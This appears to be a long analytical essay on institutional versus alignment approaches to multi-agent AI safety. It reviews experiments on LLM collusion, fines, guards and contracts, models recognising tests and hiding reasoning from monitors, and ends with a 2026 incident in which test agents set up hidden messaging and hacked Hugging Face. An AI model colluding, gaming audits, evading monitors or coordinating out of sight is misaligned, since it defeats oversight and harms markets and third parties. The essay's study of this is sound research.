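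A regulator also makes mistakes. If it wrongly penalises competing firms in 10 per cent of rounds, colluding raises a firm's chance of a penalty by only 15 percentage points, from 10 to 25 per cent. The penalty then has to exceed 750 instead of 450 to deter collusion. False alarms therefore weaken the incentive to compete, as well as hurting innocent firms.

Firms that collude also have to worry that the other will cheat. If one firm secretly raises its output to 33.75 units while its rival stays at 22.5, the price falls to 43.75 and the cheating firm earns about 1,139, roughly 127 more than it would by cooperating. But if its rival competes from then on, the firm earns 112.5 less in every later round than it would have by cooperating, so an agent that cares about the future will usually keep to the arrangement. The agents in Fish and colleagues' pricing experiment behaved consistently with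 this when they wrote notes about avoiding a price war and then kept prices up. Regulators can exploit the tension between colluding firms by rewarding one that reports its partner, as competition authorities already do.

All this assumes that an agent weighs expected gains and losses, and that it can't lower the chance of detection by hiding what it does. Language models might not behave like the firms in economics textbooks, so these assumptions need testing.

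### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a governance graph in a Cournot market with two firms and two products. Their paper is a companion to Pierucci's and is also called *Institutional AI*. Lin and colleagues had earlier found that language models divided up such a market without being told to, with each firm taking over the product it could make more cheaply.

In the new experiment, GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash ran the two firms in six combinations, three with the same model running both firms and three with different models. Each combination played 15 runs with no rule against collusion, 15 with a prompt-only rule and 15 with an enforced rule, for 90 runs per condition in total. A prompt-only rule is text that the agent receives, here a written ban on collusion and on dividing the market, with nothing outside the agent to enforce it. With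 an enforced rule, something outside the agent monitors it and blocks or penalises its actions.

Ordinary software with fixed thresholds enforced the rules. It checked public sales data for signs of collusion, such as one firm dominating a product or both firms changing their output together. It first issued a warning, then if necessary fined the firm 35, 75 or 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, it suspended the firm. Firms that went back to competing could earn credits to reduce their fines, and every agent received a notice of its status each round.

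Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured collusion by how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, compared with what competing firms would do. They combined the two measures into a scale from 0 to 4. A run reached level 4, severe collusion, if, for example, the firms specialised at more than two and a half times the competitive level.

| | No rule | Prompt-only rule | Enforced rule |
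|---|---|---|---|
| Severe collusion | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Average level | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

Enforcement reduced the number of severe collusion cases from 45 to 5, and average collusion fell in all six combinations. A ban written only in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion was higher with the ban (3.60) than without it (2.93), while with Grok-4 Fast it fell from 3.20 to 2.40.

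The fines were large enough for the penalty condition to explain the result. In the worked example, a fine of 35 per cent of a colluding firm's profit would be about 354, which would deter collusion if the regulator detected it about a third of the time. A fine of 100 per cent would need a detection rate of only about 11 per cent. But the software still penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines. Either the agents kept colluding despite the fines or the software penalised some innocent behaviour, and we can't tell which from the totals.

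A more serious problem is that the researchers measured success by specialisation and dominance, the same two things the software watched for. An agent could have learned to stay below the thresholds while keeping prices high in some other way. Total profit is a useful check because the thresholds didn't apply to it, and it fell by about 16 per cent, much less than severe collusion did. Some of that fall was probably the fines themselves, so it isn't clear how much customers would have gained. The comparison also favoured enforcement, because the researchers had screened several versions of the enforced rule before the main runs, while the written ban was one fixed text.

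Another experiment found much less benefit from fines. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a language model acted as a "Warden" and fined two or three firms in a pricing game. The fines generally had only a minor effect on collusion, and with some instructions to the firms they didn't help at all. They came to only a few per cent of overall profit. In the worked example, fines that small would have no effect, because a fine has to take about 11 per cent of a colluding firm's profit to deter it, even if detection is certain. The two experiments also used different games and different kinds of enforcer, so the size of the fines may not fully explain the difference in results.

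### Rules that turn agents against each other

Penalties also affect how agents treat one another. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents, their task and their goals the same and changed only the rule about who suffers when a group fails.

Three copies of a language model each held some resources and had three rounds to build up a common fund. If the fund reached a target, everyone survived. If it didn't, one of five rules determined which agents the game eliminated. Elimination stood for real events such as an operator throttling or shutting down an agent. Chen tried 19 ways of dividing 12 units of resources, each with targets from 1 to 12, for 228 situations. Across the five rules and seven models, this came to 33,924 games.

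Under the "all-or-nothing" rule, nobody was eliminated until the end, when all three agents went if the fund was still short. Under each of the other rules, every failed round before the last cost one agent its place: a random agent, the one the group voted out, the poorest or the richest. The results for four of the models show the average share of agents eliminated:

| Model | All-or-nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
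|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41% | 16% | 18% | 48% | 9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 40% | 76% | 71% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 13% | 13% | 16% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 21% | 47% | 46% | 58% |

Across the seven models, the gap between the safest and the most dangerous rule ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points. All-or-nothing was the safest rule for six of the models. With Gemini 3 Pro, however, it was far less safe than eliminating the richest agent, which was the most dangerous rule for Claude Haiku 4.5. An operator who tested a rule on one model and then switched to another could make the system much less safe, even with the same rule.

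Averages also don't show how losses are distributed across games. Under all-or-nothing, the agents survive or disappear together, so the 41 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro means it lost the whole group in about 41 per cent of games. Some operators might rather lose one agent often than lose all of them sometimes.

Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it by themselves. But if nobody contributes in the first round, the poorest agent is eliminated and the others keep their resources for another round. One model reasoned that giving nothing would ensure that another agent stayed poorest and was eliminated.

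Chen then removed the sentence that told GPT-5.1 which agent would bear the loss, but left the payoffs unchanged. In games of a single round, the elimination of a poorest agent fell from 81 to 22 per cent. This complicates the interpretation of the penalty condition, because only the wording had changed, though the agents may simply not have known whom they could sacrifice. Keeping the bad rule secret gave only brief protection. In games of three rounds, the rate was 65 per cent even without the sentence, because the agents often worked out the rule after seeing the first elimination.

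The game is deliberately simple, with three agents, no communication and one kind of loss, and most of the models were small or inexpensive even when Chen tested them. The percentages therefore don't predict how often agents in a company would harm each other. The design does show that the rule caused the difference, since nothing else changed. *Artificial Institutions* (2026) supports the general point with different rules. In its experiment, changing who could communicate, who moved first or who met whom changed group outcomes, even though the agents' preferences and payoff instructions stayed the same.

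### Persuading an agent or stopping it

The enforced rules discussed so far punished agents after they acted. Software guards can also check an action and block it before it takes effect. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports the first study from the POLIS research programme, which compared such guards with written rules.

In one experiment, an AI agent working for an organisation held a confidential file and needed a specialist to finish a task. It could use a specialist inside the organisation, or an outside one if it got permission to send the file out. Using the outside specialist without permission was always worth 10 points, and asking for approval was worth 9. Using the inside specialist was worth 10 points in the easiest version and as little as 2 in the hardest, to make keeping the file inside less attractive. With no rule at all, the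 agent sent the file out without permission in none of the easiest cases and about 21 per cent of the hardest.

Abdullah X ran 384 episodes under each of six conditions, using four models:

| Condition | Episodes with a violation | Tasks finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 | 332 |
| Brief prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
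| Weaker guard | 22 | 358 |
| Stronger guard | 0 | 367 |

The stronger guard checked each action against a reliable record of what the file's owner had allowed. The weaker one relied on information that could become wrong during the task. Although the weaker guard worked as designed, it let some agents do things it should have stopped. Of its 22 failures, 18 involved DeepSeek V3.2 and four involved Mistral Small 4. The other two models had none, so a developer who tested the weaker guard only on them would have seen no sign of a problem.

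The detailed prompt and the stronger guard have the same score for different reasons. Agents with the detailed prompt never tried to break the rule, while agents with the stronger guard tried in 51 episodes and the guard blocked them every time. In 44 of those episodes, the agent still finished the task in a permitted way after being blocked.

The difference matters when conditions change. In a separate test with reworded tasks, the violation rate was 1.7 per cent with the detailed prompt and still zero with the stronger guard. Adding the file's original permission to the detailed prompt gave the agent more relevant information, yet violations rose from 0 to 7. A change of wording can affect a language model in ways that are hard to predict. A guard is more predictable, but this helps only if its records are right.

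Even with zero violations in 384 episodes, the true rate could be nearly 1 per cent by the usual statistical standard. A company whose agents handled 10,000 such files a day might then have close to 100 violations a day. The study also can't show whether code is better than text in general, because the agents with the detailed prompt received different information from those with the guards. Abdullah X acknowledges this and plans to vary the information and the enforcement separately. Only one model made decisions in the three-role workflow, so the study is mostly evidence about how institutions affect an individual agent.

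In another part of the study, four agents did act separately, sharing 100 units of computing power. None could receive credit for a request above 30 units. Among agents that needed fewer than 30, the number asking for exactly 30 rose from 2 in 512 to 23 in 512 when they knew the limit. A short instruction to ask only for what they needed reduced the number to zero. The effect is small, but designers should expect some agents to treat a limit as a target when it is published, as it is in a governance graph.

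### Why a written rule worked in one study and failed in another

Applying a written rule took more judgment in the Cournot market than in the POLIS workflow. Sending a confidential file to another organisation is a single, identifiable act that the POLIS rule forbids. Collusion in the Cournot market was a pattern in two firms' choices over many rounds. A firm that makes less of one product this round may be colluding or may just be responding to its costs, and the model has to decide which it is doing.

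Agents in the POLIS workflow also gave up much less by obeying. An agent that asked for approval got 9 points instead of 10, and the detailed prompt told it to take this route when it needed outside help. The Cournot firms had instructions to maximise profit, and obeying the ban meant giving some of it up. Garra's pricing agents were in the same position, and his warning lowered their prices only part of the way.

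The texts differed too. In the POLIS study, there were 27 violations with the brief prompt and none with the detailed one, apparently because the detailed prompt dealt with difficult cases and offered an alternative. A better ban might have done more in the Cournot market, especially since the one that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used seems to have helped Grok-4 Fast. It is too early to conclude that prompts can't restrain agents that are trying to make money. The best way to find out would be to test the same range of prompts and enforced rules in both settings, which nobody has done yet.

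For now, it makes sense to choose the method by the kind of harm. When a single action is clearly forbidden and the agent has an acceptable alternative, a detailed instruction prevents most violations with little effort, and a guard can catch the rest. A guard is little use against collusion, because each firm's output is legal on its own and there is no single action to block. Penalties for the overall pattern suit collusion better, provided they are large enough and someone can detect the pattern.

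### What small games leave out

Most real markets have more than two sellers, and adding sellers can reduce collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that three language-model agents that valued future profits raised prices by 36 per cent, four by 11 per cent and five by 3 per cent. Collusion also broke down when language models faced an older type of pricing algorithm, which couldn't interpret their attempts to cooperate. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that mixing language models from different companies didn't disrupt collusion in the same way, perhaps because the models could interpret each other's signals well enough. Two-firm experiments may therefore exaggerate how often agents will collude in a crowded market. They may also make enforcement look easier than it is, since a regulator watching many sellers has many more combinations of sellers to check.

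The earlier experiments, including the Cournot study, also timed their interventions unrealistically. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) points out that these interventions acted on collusion while it was forming. A real authority usually steps in after prices have been high for some time. By then the agents' records contain a long history of cooperation, and a fine that would have prevented collusion may not be enough to end it.

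Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues wrote the formula for demand in their simulation, so they could calculate exactly what competing firms would do and use that to set their thresholds. A regulator in a real industry has to estimate demand and costs from incomplete data, often supplied by the firms under investigation, and high prices may reflect expensive materials rather than collusion. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) suggests a more direct test, checking whether the agents punish a firm that undercuts the others. An investigator can make a simulated firm cut its price and watch how the other responds, but with real firms would need the authority to run such a test or would have to wait for a price cut. The paper also cites work by Lee and Park showing that a monitor can miss collusion if it relies on the reasoning that models write down.

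The enforcers in these games have no budgets or careers to protect, and they never run out of staff. Firms can't sue them, and nobody lobbies their superiors. They also apply rules written for a market that the researchers understood completely, whereas real rule-makers can't foresee every case.

Human institutions also assume that each participant is one lasting person, but an operator can copy an agent in seconds. Gurney and Morstatter (2026), in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*, ran a simulation in which 16 agents and 16 exact copies completed 64 tasks under three sets of rules. The first set treated each copy as a new, independent supplier, the second as extra capacity belonging to the original agent, and the third as a successor that shared some of the original's duties. The work was identical in all three cases, but who owned the copy, who owed the work and who got paid depended on the rules.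 Gurney and Morstatter don't claim to have shown which arrangement gives agents better incentives.

Whether a penalty works could depend on whether it falls on the agent or on its operator. If a marketplace suspends an agent but treats its copy as a new supplier, the owner can return almost at once with a clean record. Törnberg wants to hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, with records that show which agent did what. A fine then has to reach an operator who can pay it and who has enough control over the agent to change what it does.

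## Why institutions still depend on how each system behaves

Even a fine imposed on the right operator works only if a rule covers what the agent did and someone can prove the agent did it. Nobody can write a rule for every case or check every action. Defenders of alignment research argue that institutions work anyway because most of their members behave acceptably when no rule applies or nobody is checking. If AI agents don't, better rules will only partly make up for it.

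### Rules that run out

Economists and lawyers call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what to do in every situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compared such contracts with the reward functions that developers use to train AI agents. A reward function scores what the agent does, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

Suppose a buyer agrees to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday. Neither side expects a delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or a payment if the peas are rotten, but the agreement covers neither event. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because drafting more clauses costs money, because no court could verify some of the facts that matter, and sometimes because they would rather settle a question later, when they know more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think reward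 functions have gaps for much the same reasons, and that the resulting errors are routine and largely unavoidable. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

More precise incentives can make the gaps worse. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend time on test practice that they would have spent on creative problem-solving. Economists have shown that it can be better to weaken rewards for work that is easy to measure, so that they don't crowd out work that is hard to measure. Similarly, if a marketplace fines AI agents for high prices, the agents might keep prices down by selling worse products.

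In another example, a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later somebody leaves a vase in its path, and the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person with an equivalent contract would walk around the vase because law and custom add an unwritten term to her contract. She knows she might have to pay for the vase or lose her job if she broke it, and she would probably feel guilty.

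Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI that can consult society's norms as people do. They don't want developers to build one community's values into a system, because the right action varies so much. If a robot is carrying boxes of equipment for trauma patients, for instance, nobody may care whether it breaks a vase on the way.

In this argument, institutions supply the missing terms that alignment depends on, but they also depend on agents that look for those terms and act on them. If the robot were fined for breaking vases, it would learn to avoid breaking them but might still knock over a lamp.

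### A contract that can't cover effort

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that rules alone can't always make up for agents' selfishness. In their main example, two firms have AI agents develop software together. Each agent can take part and work hard, take part but slack off, or back out and still use what the other builds. The numbers below are invented, but they fit the formula Huang and colleagues used to generate games for their experiments.

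If both agents back out, each firm earns 8. If one backs out while the other works hard, the first firm earns 28 and the second earns 2. Without a contract, backing out is always the more profitable choice, so both agents do it. A fine of 12 for backing out solves that problem, because an agent can then always earn more by taking part. But no outsider can tell hard work from slacking, so the contract has to treat them alike. The first firm's earnings are then:

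| | Second agent works hard | Second agent slacks |
|---|---|---|
| First agent works hard | 20 | 17 |
| First agent slacks | 22 | 16 |

The firms earn the most in total, 40, when both agents work hard. But either agent could then slack, which would earn its own firm 2 more and cost the other firm 3. The agents are more likely to settle into one working hard and the other slacking, for a total of 39, because neither can then do better by changing its own behaviour. A larger fine wouldn't help, because both agents are already taking part.

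Now suppose each agent also cares about the other firm. An agent no longer prefers to slack once it gives the other firm's earnings more than two thirds of the weight it gives its own firm's. Both agents can then settle on working hard. Huang and colleagues call such agents prosocial.

A prosocial agent isn't necessarily aligned in the narrow sense. It passes up 2 points that its owner might have wanted, so an owner who cares only about profit would prefer a selfish agent. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* similarly argues that prompting or training models to be prosocial can help when providers and users choose to do it. It may therefore take a rule to get prosocial agents into the market.

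### What the theorem assumes

Huang and colleagues prove a general result that selfish agents achieve less on average than the best collective result, whatever combination of penalties, payments, restrictions and recommendations the designer uses. The proof assumes that the rules respond only to differences the enforcers can verify. It also assumes that, under any permitted rules, situations will sometimes arise in which no best joint choice is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing their own choice alone.

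The second assumption nearly contains the conclusion. If selfish agents can't settle on the best result in some situations, and can't beat it in the others, their average result must fall short of the best. The paper is more useful where it identifies two conditions, both common in ordinary business, that make the assumption true. Under the first, an agent can defect for its own gain and leave the same evidence as if it had cooperated. Under the second, enforcers can see the defection but can't impose a penalty as large as the gain from it. For example, a company with $1 million can't pay a $10 million fine.

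The loss that the theorem guarantees may be small, and in the example it is 1 point out of 40. It disappears if the enforcers can verify everything relevant and set penalties as high as they like. The economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole also argued in 1999 that when people can't describe some events in a contract, they can often solve the problem by writing the contract in terms of payoffs. To do so, they must forecast how likely the payoffs are and commit to not renegotiating, and other economists doubt that people can do this in practice.

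The proof that prosocial agents close the gap also holds only if the agents know enough to identify the best joint choice and each gives enough weight to the total. Even then, the best choice becomes an equilibrium but may not be the only one. Huang and colleagues warn that a single selfish agent can make a prosocial group collapse.

### What models did under these contracts

Huang and colleagues had five models play games with hidden effort, including GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Some agents had instructions to maximise their own payoff, some to maximise the group's, and some had neither. Before choosing, the agents in two of the conditions could negotiate a contract, which either nobody enforced or a program did. The table gives the share of games that reached the best collective result when the game was a prisoner's dilemma:

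| | Selfish instruction | No instruction | Prosocial instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 9% | 99.5% |
| Unenforced contract | 10% | 89% | 100% |
| Enforced contract | 39% | 87% | 99.9% |

Enforcement helped the selfish agents, but they still missed the best result in most games. Under enforced contracts, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents fell from about 60 percentage points to 16 when the game had no hidden effort, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. This fits the theory, since without hidden effort the contract could cover everything that mattered.

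The results in the prosocial column are good evidence of what a group of prosocial agents could achieve, but not that developers can reliably produce such agents. The agents could see all the payoffs, so an instruction to maximise the total nearly gave them the answer. The instruction was also only a rule in a prompt, and the written ban in the Cournot market showed how little such a rule may achieve when an agent has a competing goal. Huang and colleagues suggest that training could embed a prosocial disposition more deeply.

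The middle column is the most surprising. In simpler games without a contract or an instruction, four of the five models were practically indistinguishable from selfish players. Yet without an instruction they reached the best result in 89 per cent of games after making an agreement that nobody enforced and that couldn't mention effort. Perhaps negotiating led them to treat the task as a joint one. Whatever the reason, a willingness to honour the spirit of an agreement may achieve much of what Huang and colleagues want from prosociality.

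In a second experiment, five agents fished from a shared pond for up to 12 months. Selfish agents tried to take more than the contract allowed in 28 per cent of rounds, even when a program enforced the limit. Making all five agents prosocial raised the total catch by about 120 fish on average, compared with a sustainable maximum of 600 if the fish bred at a steady rate. Enforced contracts didn't raise the catch compared with no contract. The agents set limits far below what the pond could support, and when a contract was clearly inefficient, they renegotiated it in only 12 per cent of rounds. So an institution can also fail because its members write bad rules, even if they care about the group.

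### What a mechanism makes possible and what models choose

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. One of their games is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. They added one of four kinds of mechanism to each game:

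- Repetition: the same players meet again and remember what happened.
- Reputation: players change partners each round but can see a partner's record.
- Mediation: players can let a third party choose for them, by a plan that everyone knows in advance.
- Contracts: players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

A contract solves the prisoner's dilemma easily. If the contract requires anyone who defects to pay the other player 2 points, defecting against a cooperator earns 1 point instead of 3, and cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does.

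Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four kinds can sustain full cooperation among selfish players in these games. Repetition and reputation also require a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation covers a version in which players can also see the records of a partner's past partners. But in every case, it is also an equilibrium for everybody to reject the contract or ignore the mechanism and defect. A proof that cooperation is possible under a rule therefore doesn't guarantee that it will happen.

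An experiment tested what models choose by having six of them play four games against one another, each told to maximise its own points. They made more than 50,000 decisions in total. In the table, a score of 0 is the result if everyone defects and 100 is the result if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that score best.

| Mechanism | All models equally common | After users switch |
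|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, own record only | 32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediation | 70 | 100 |
| Contracts | 80 | 100 |

Mechanisms that can all produce full cooperation in theory gave very different results. Reputation worked badly, partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Results also varied by model. With mediation, Gemini 3 Flash scored about 87 and GPT-4o only 24. These differences, like Chen's finding that no rule was safest for every model, mean a designer has to test a mechanism on the agents that will use it.

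The last column is some of the best evidence for the institutional view. Competition between selfish agents increased cooperation under a suitable mechanism, but without one it removed the little cooperation there was. However, the contracts depended on actions that everyone could see, so *CoopEval* leaves out the hidden effort that caused the problems in Huang and colleagues' work. The simulation also assumes that users choose models by their scores in these particular games.

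### When the monitors are AI systems too

Whatever the rule, someone has to notice violations, and AI agents act too often for people to do this alone. Suppose, for illustration, that a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of them harmful. A monitor that catches 95 per cent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms a day, of which only 95 will be real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, the company needs about 105 full-time reviewers. It will be tempted to give the reviewing to an AI system as well.

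Ordinary software could monitor the Cournot market because it only had to compare sales figures with fixed thresholds, but judging whether an agent's legal advice served the client requires a system that understands the law and the client's situation. The more judgement a rule requires, the more its enforcement depends on the monitor's alignment. Adding a second AI to watch the first only helps if the second is more trustworthy or fails in different ways.

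Audits have a related weakness, because developers and outside inspectors usually test a model in artificial situations and assume it will behave similarly in real ones. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, found that models can often tell the two apart. The same year, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that evaluates AI models, found that models broke rules less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026 noted that models had more commonly become able to tell tests from real use.

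Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations of a certain kind. If it behaved the same way in tests, it would have a 12 per cent chance of getting through 20 of them without a violation. If it recognised 80 per cent of tests and behaved well in those, its chance would rise to 67 per cent, so an auditor would have little reason to trust a clean record.

Inspectors have dealt with this problem before. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors of AI can likewise examine records of real use, but they will find problems only after release. They will also probably need AI to read the records.

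Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives monitors something more to check. In July 2025 researchers from several leading AI companies and institutes called this a valuable but fragile opportunity. OpenAI had found that penalising a model for suspicious reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat, and its later tests with Apollo Research found passages of reasoning that people struggled to interpret. However, an OpenAI study of December 2025 found that most leading reasoning models were still fairly easy to monitor. An institution that relies on this reasoning as evidence needs developers to keep it readable, which is a technical choice made during training.

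### Copies of the same agent

Human institutions often get reliable decisions from unreliable people by asking several of them. If nine reviewers are each right 80 per cent of the time and err independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. Nine copies of one model that all make the same mistakes are still right only 80 per cent of the time. Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) reported that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

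Similarity between AI systems also weakens the separation of powers. A legislature can restrain a president partly because its members want different things and stand to gain from exposing wrongdoing. If copies of one model write the rules, apply them and hear the appeals, the three bodies may share the same dispositions even though they are formally separate.

An operator can replace an agent that has a bad record with a fresh copy, so a marketplace has to attach the record to the operator or to the underlying model. If the record is attached to the model, a regulator may hesitate to suspend that model, because thousands of honest users may rely on it and suspension would punish them all.

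### Institutions that don't need virtue

Defenders of institutions can answer that human institutions have never required virtuous members. James Madison defended the US Constitution by arguing that officials' ambitions would keep one another in check. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) credits the police and the courts with dramatically reducing violence by giving people incentives to cooperate. Institutions also tolerate failure. Banks budget for fraud, and shops for theft, because preventing every case would cost more than it saved.

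A market simulation gives this answer some support. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, had 18 selfish AI agents trade goods and then added hostile agents that took goods without paying. A neutral mediator could carry out trades so that neither side could cheat. Trade continued even after the researchers refined the attackers' instructions several times. Under the most effective attack, the honest agents earned 13 per cent less than they did against simpler attackers. Ng and Shen ran each condition only once and used one model, so the figure may differ in other runs or with other models. Their mediator was also incorruptible software that could see exactly what each side delivered.

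Tax collection, for example, depends heavily on such records. The US tax authority estimates that people fail to report about 1 per cent of their wages, which employers report separately and withhold tax from, but more than half of the income that nobody else reports. People with the second kind of income aren't necessarily less honest. Enforcement works well without relying on honesty where there is good evidence, but elsewhere a society relies on conscience or accepts large losses. It can tolerate those losses because unpaid tax rarely causes a catastrophe.

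### Overseers who know less than the systems they oversee

People routinely oversee others who know more than they do. Patients depend on surgeons, and company boards depend on engineers. This works because the overseers can often judge the result afterwards, ask a rival expert, and penalize misconduct. Very capable AI could weaken all three safeguards.

Judging results is easiest when they are quick and visible. Anyone can see whether a bridge is standing, but a government that follows an AI system's economic advice for ten years may never learn whether other advice would have been better. A second opinion adds little if it comes from a system with the same blind spots. Penalties can also fall short, because a system that could take lasting control of the computers it runs on would gain more than any fine could take away. This is the second condition in Huang and colleagues' paper, that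 the temptation exceeds the largest possible penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics a distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. An operator may keep the right to switch a system off but lack the information to know when to do it. The system would then be making the decisions, even though the formal rules had not changed.

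More capability doesn't by itself produce cooperation either. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue that developers mostly train AI as if the world were a fixed source of feedback, although deploying a system changes the world around it. They expect an extremely capable system trained this way to cooperate poorly. Their position paper is about systems that don't exist yet, but the results of Tewolde and colleagues are partly consistent with it. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o, the oldest model they tested, cooperated about half the time in most games, while the newer models nearly always defected. With mediation or contracts, however, most of the newer models did much better than GPT-4o. More capable agents may respond more strongly to incentives, which would help cooperation where rules cover everything important but harm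 it where they have gaps.

The institutional answer is therefore convincing for most present uses of AI, where mistakes are visible and people can correct them. It is much weaker when nobody can tell good work from bad, when the checkers share the faults they are looking for, or when one failure could be irreversible. A failure rate of one in 1,000 is tolerable for card payments, but if 10,000 copies of a system each had that chance of causing a disaster, about ten disasters would follow. Larger penalties would do little to prevent this, so the remaining options are to make each system more reliable or keep it away from tasks where it could cause a disaster.

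### Proposals that join the two

Huang and colleagues proved that mechanisms aren't enough. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, a group that includes several of Huang's co-authors, say that "aligned individuals are not enough" either, and that designers have to work on groups as well. Huang and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by admitting an agent to a group only after checking that it is prosocial, perhaps by letting agents inspect one another's code. A line in a prompt is easy to inspect, but it may not control what the agent does. A disposition that comes from training is probably more dependable but much harder to see, so enforcing the admission rule would first require technical research.

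In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a broader proposal to align AI systems and the institutions around them, at the same time, with what people value. They think information about values gets lost on its way through institutions. For example, a person wants meaningful connection, which a recommendation system records as engagement, the company counts as daily active users, and investors see as quarterly revenue. An AI system that raises engagement then does what the company asked without giving the person the connection they wanted. They also argue that shared goals are hard to express, and that democratic correction takes years while technology changes quickly.

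As a remedy, Edelman and colleagues propose "thick models of value", which would record why people care about something as well as what they choose, so that a system could distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling. They apply the idea to AI agents, negotiation, markets and regulation, and say it doesn't impose one view of a good life. But someone still has to decide which choices express a real value and which are only habit or addiction, and whoever decides gains considerable power. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is mostly theoretical, with few implementations. For now, it is more useful for explaining why aligning a system with its operator may not be enough than for solving that problem.

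Law-following AI is a narrower and more concrete proposal. In 2025 the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter proposed that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when users order them to break it. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents loyal enough to commit crimes for their principals. The danger is greatest in government, because officials who want to abuse power have until now needed people to carry out their orders, and some of them refuse. The scholars want the law to place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them rights, and to require proof that an agent follows the law before it takes on certain roles.

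Having an AI agent follow the law would give it guidance where its instructions are incomplete, much as the worker in the vase example relies on law and custom. Each company also wouldn't have to invent its own ethics. But the law has gaps too, and an agent would often have to predict how a court would rule. A law-following pricing agent could still overcharge customers, since that is generally lawful. In a country with unjust laws, obeying them could make the agent more dangerous.

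Law-following AI also divides the work between the two camps fairly clearly. Legislators would decide which laws an agent must put before its user's wishes and who is liable if it doesn't. Researchers would have to make the agent obey those laws in unfamiliar situations and prove to a regulator that it does, without relying only on tests the agent might recognise.

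## What the agent incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a test with tens of thousands of AI agents. It gave them written limits, kept them off the internet and monitored its network, but hundreds of them still broke into another company's systems. Supporters of alignment research and supporters of institution-building can both cite this case. OpenAI and outside investigators have published enough detail to check how well it supports each side.

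### The attack on Hugging Face

The test measured how well OpenAI's models could attack software. Each agent received a program with a known weakness and had to use it to retrieve hidden data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such work, because it wanted to see the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers also use.

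Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, have never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

On 8 July, some agents discovered that they could leave notes in a shared store of software packages, although they were not meant to talk to one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents had used the main message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. They assigned one another work and set up a system for vetoing risky plans. Some agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the task but would give the others useful information.

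Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its production systems, obtained some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

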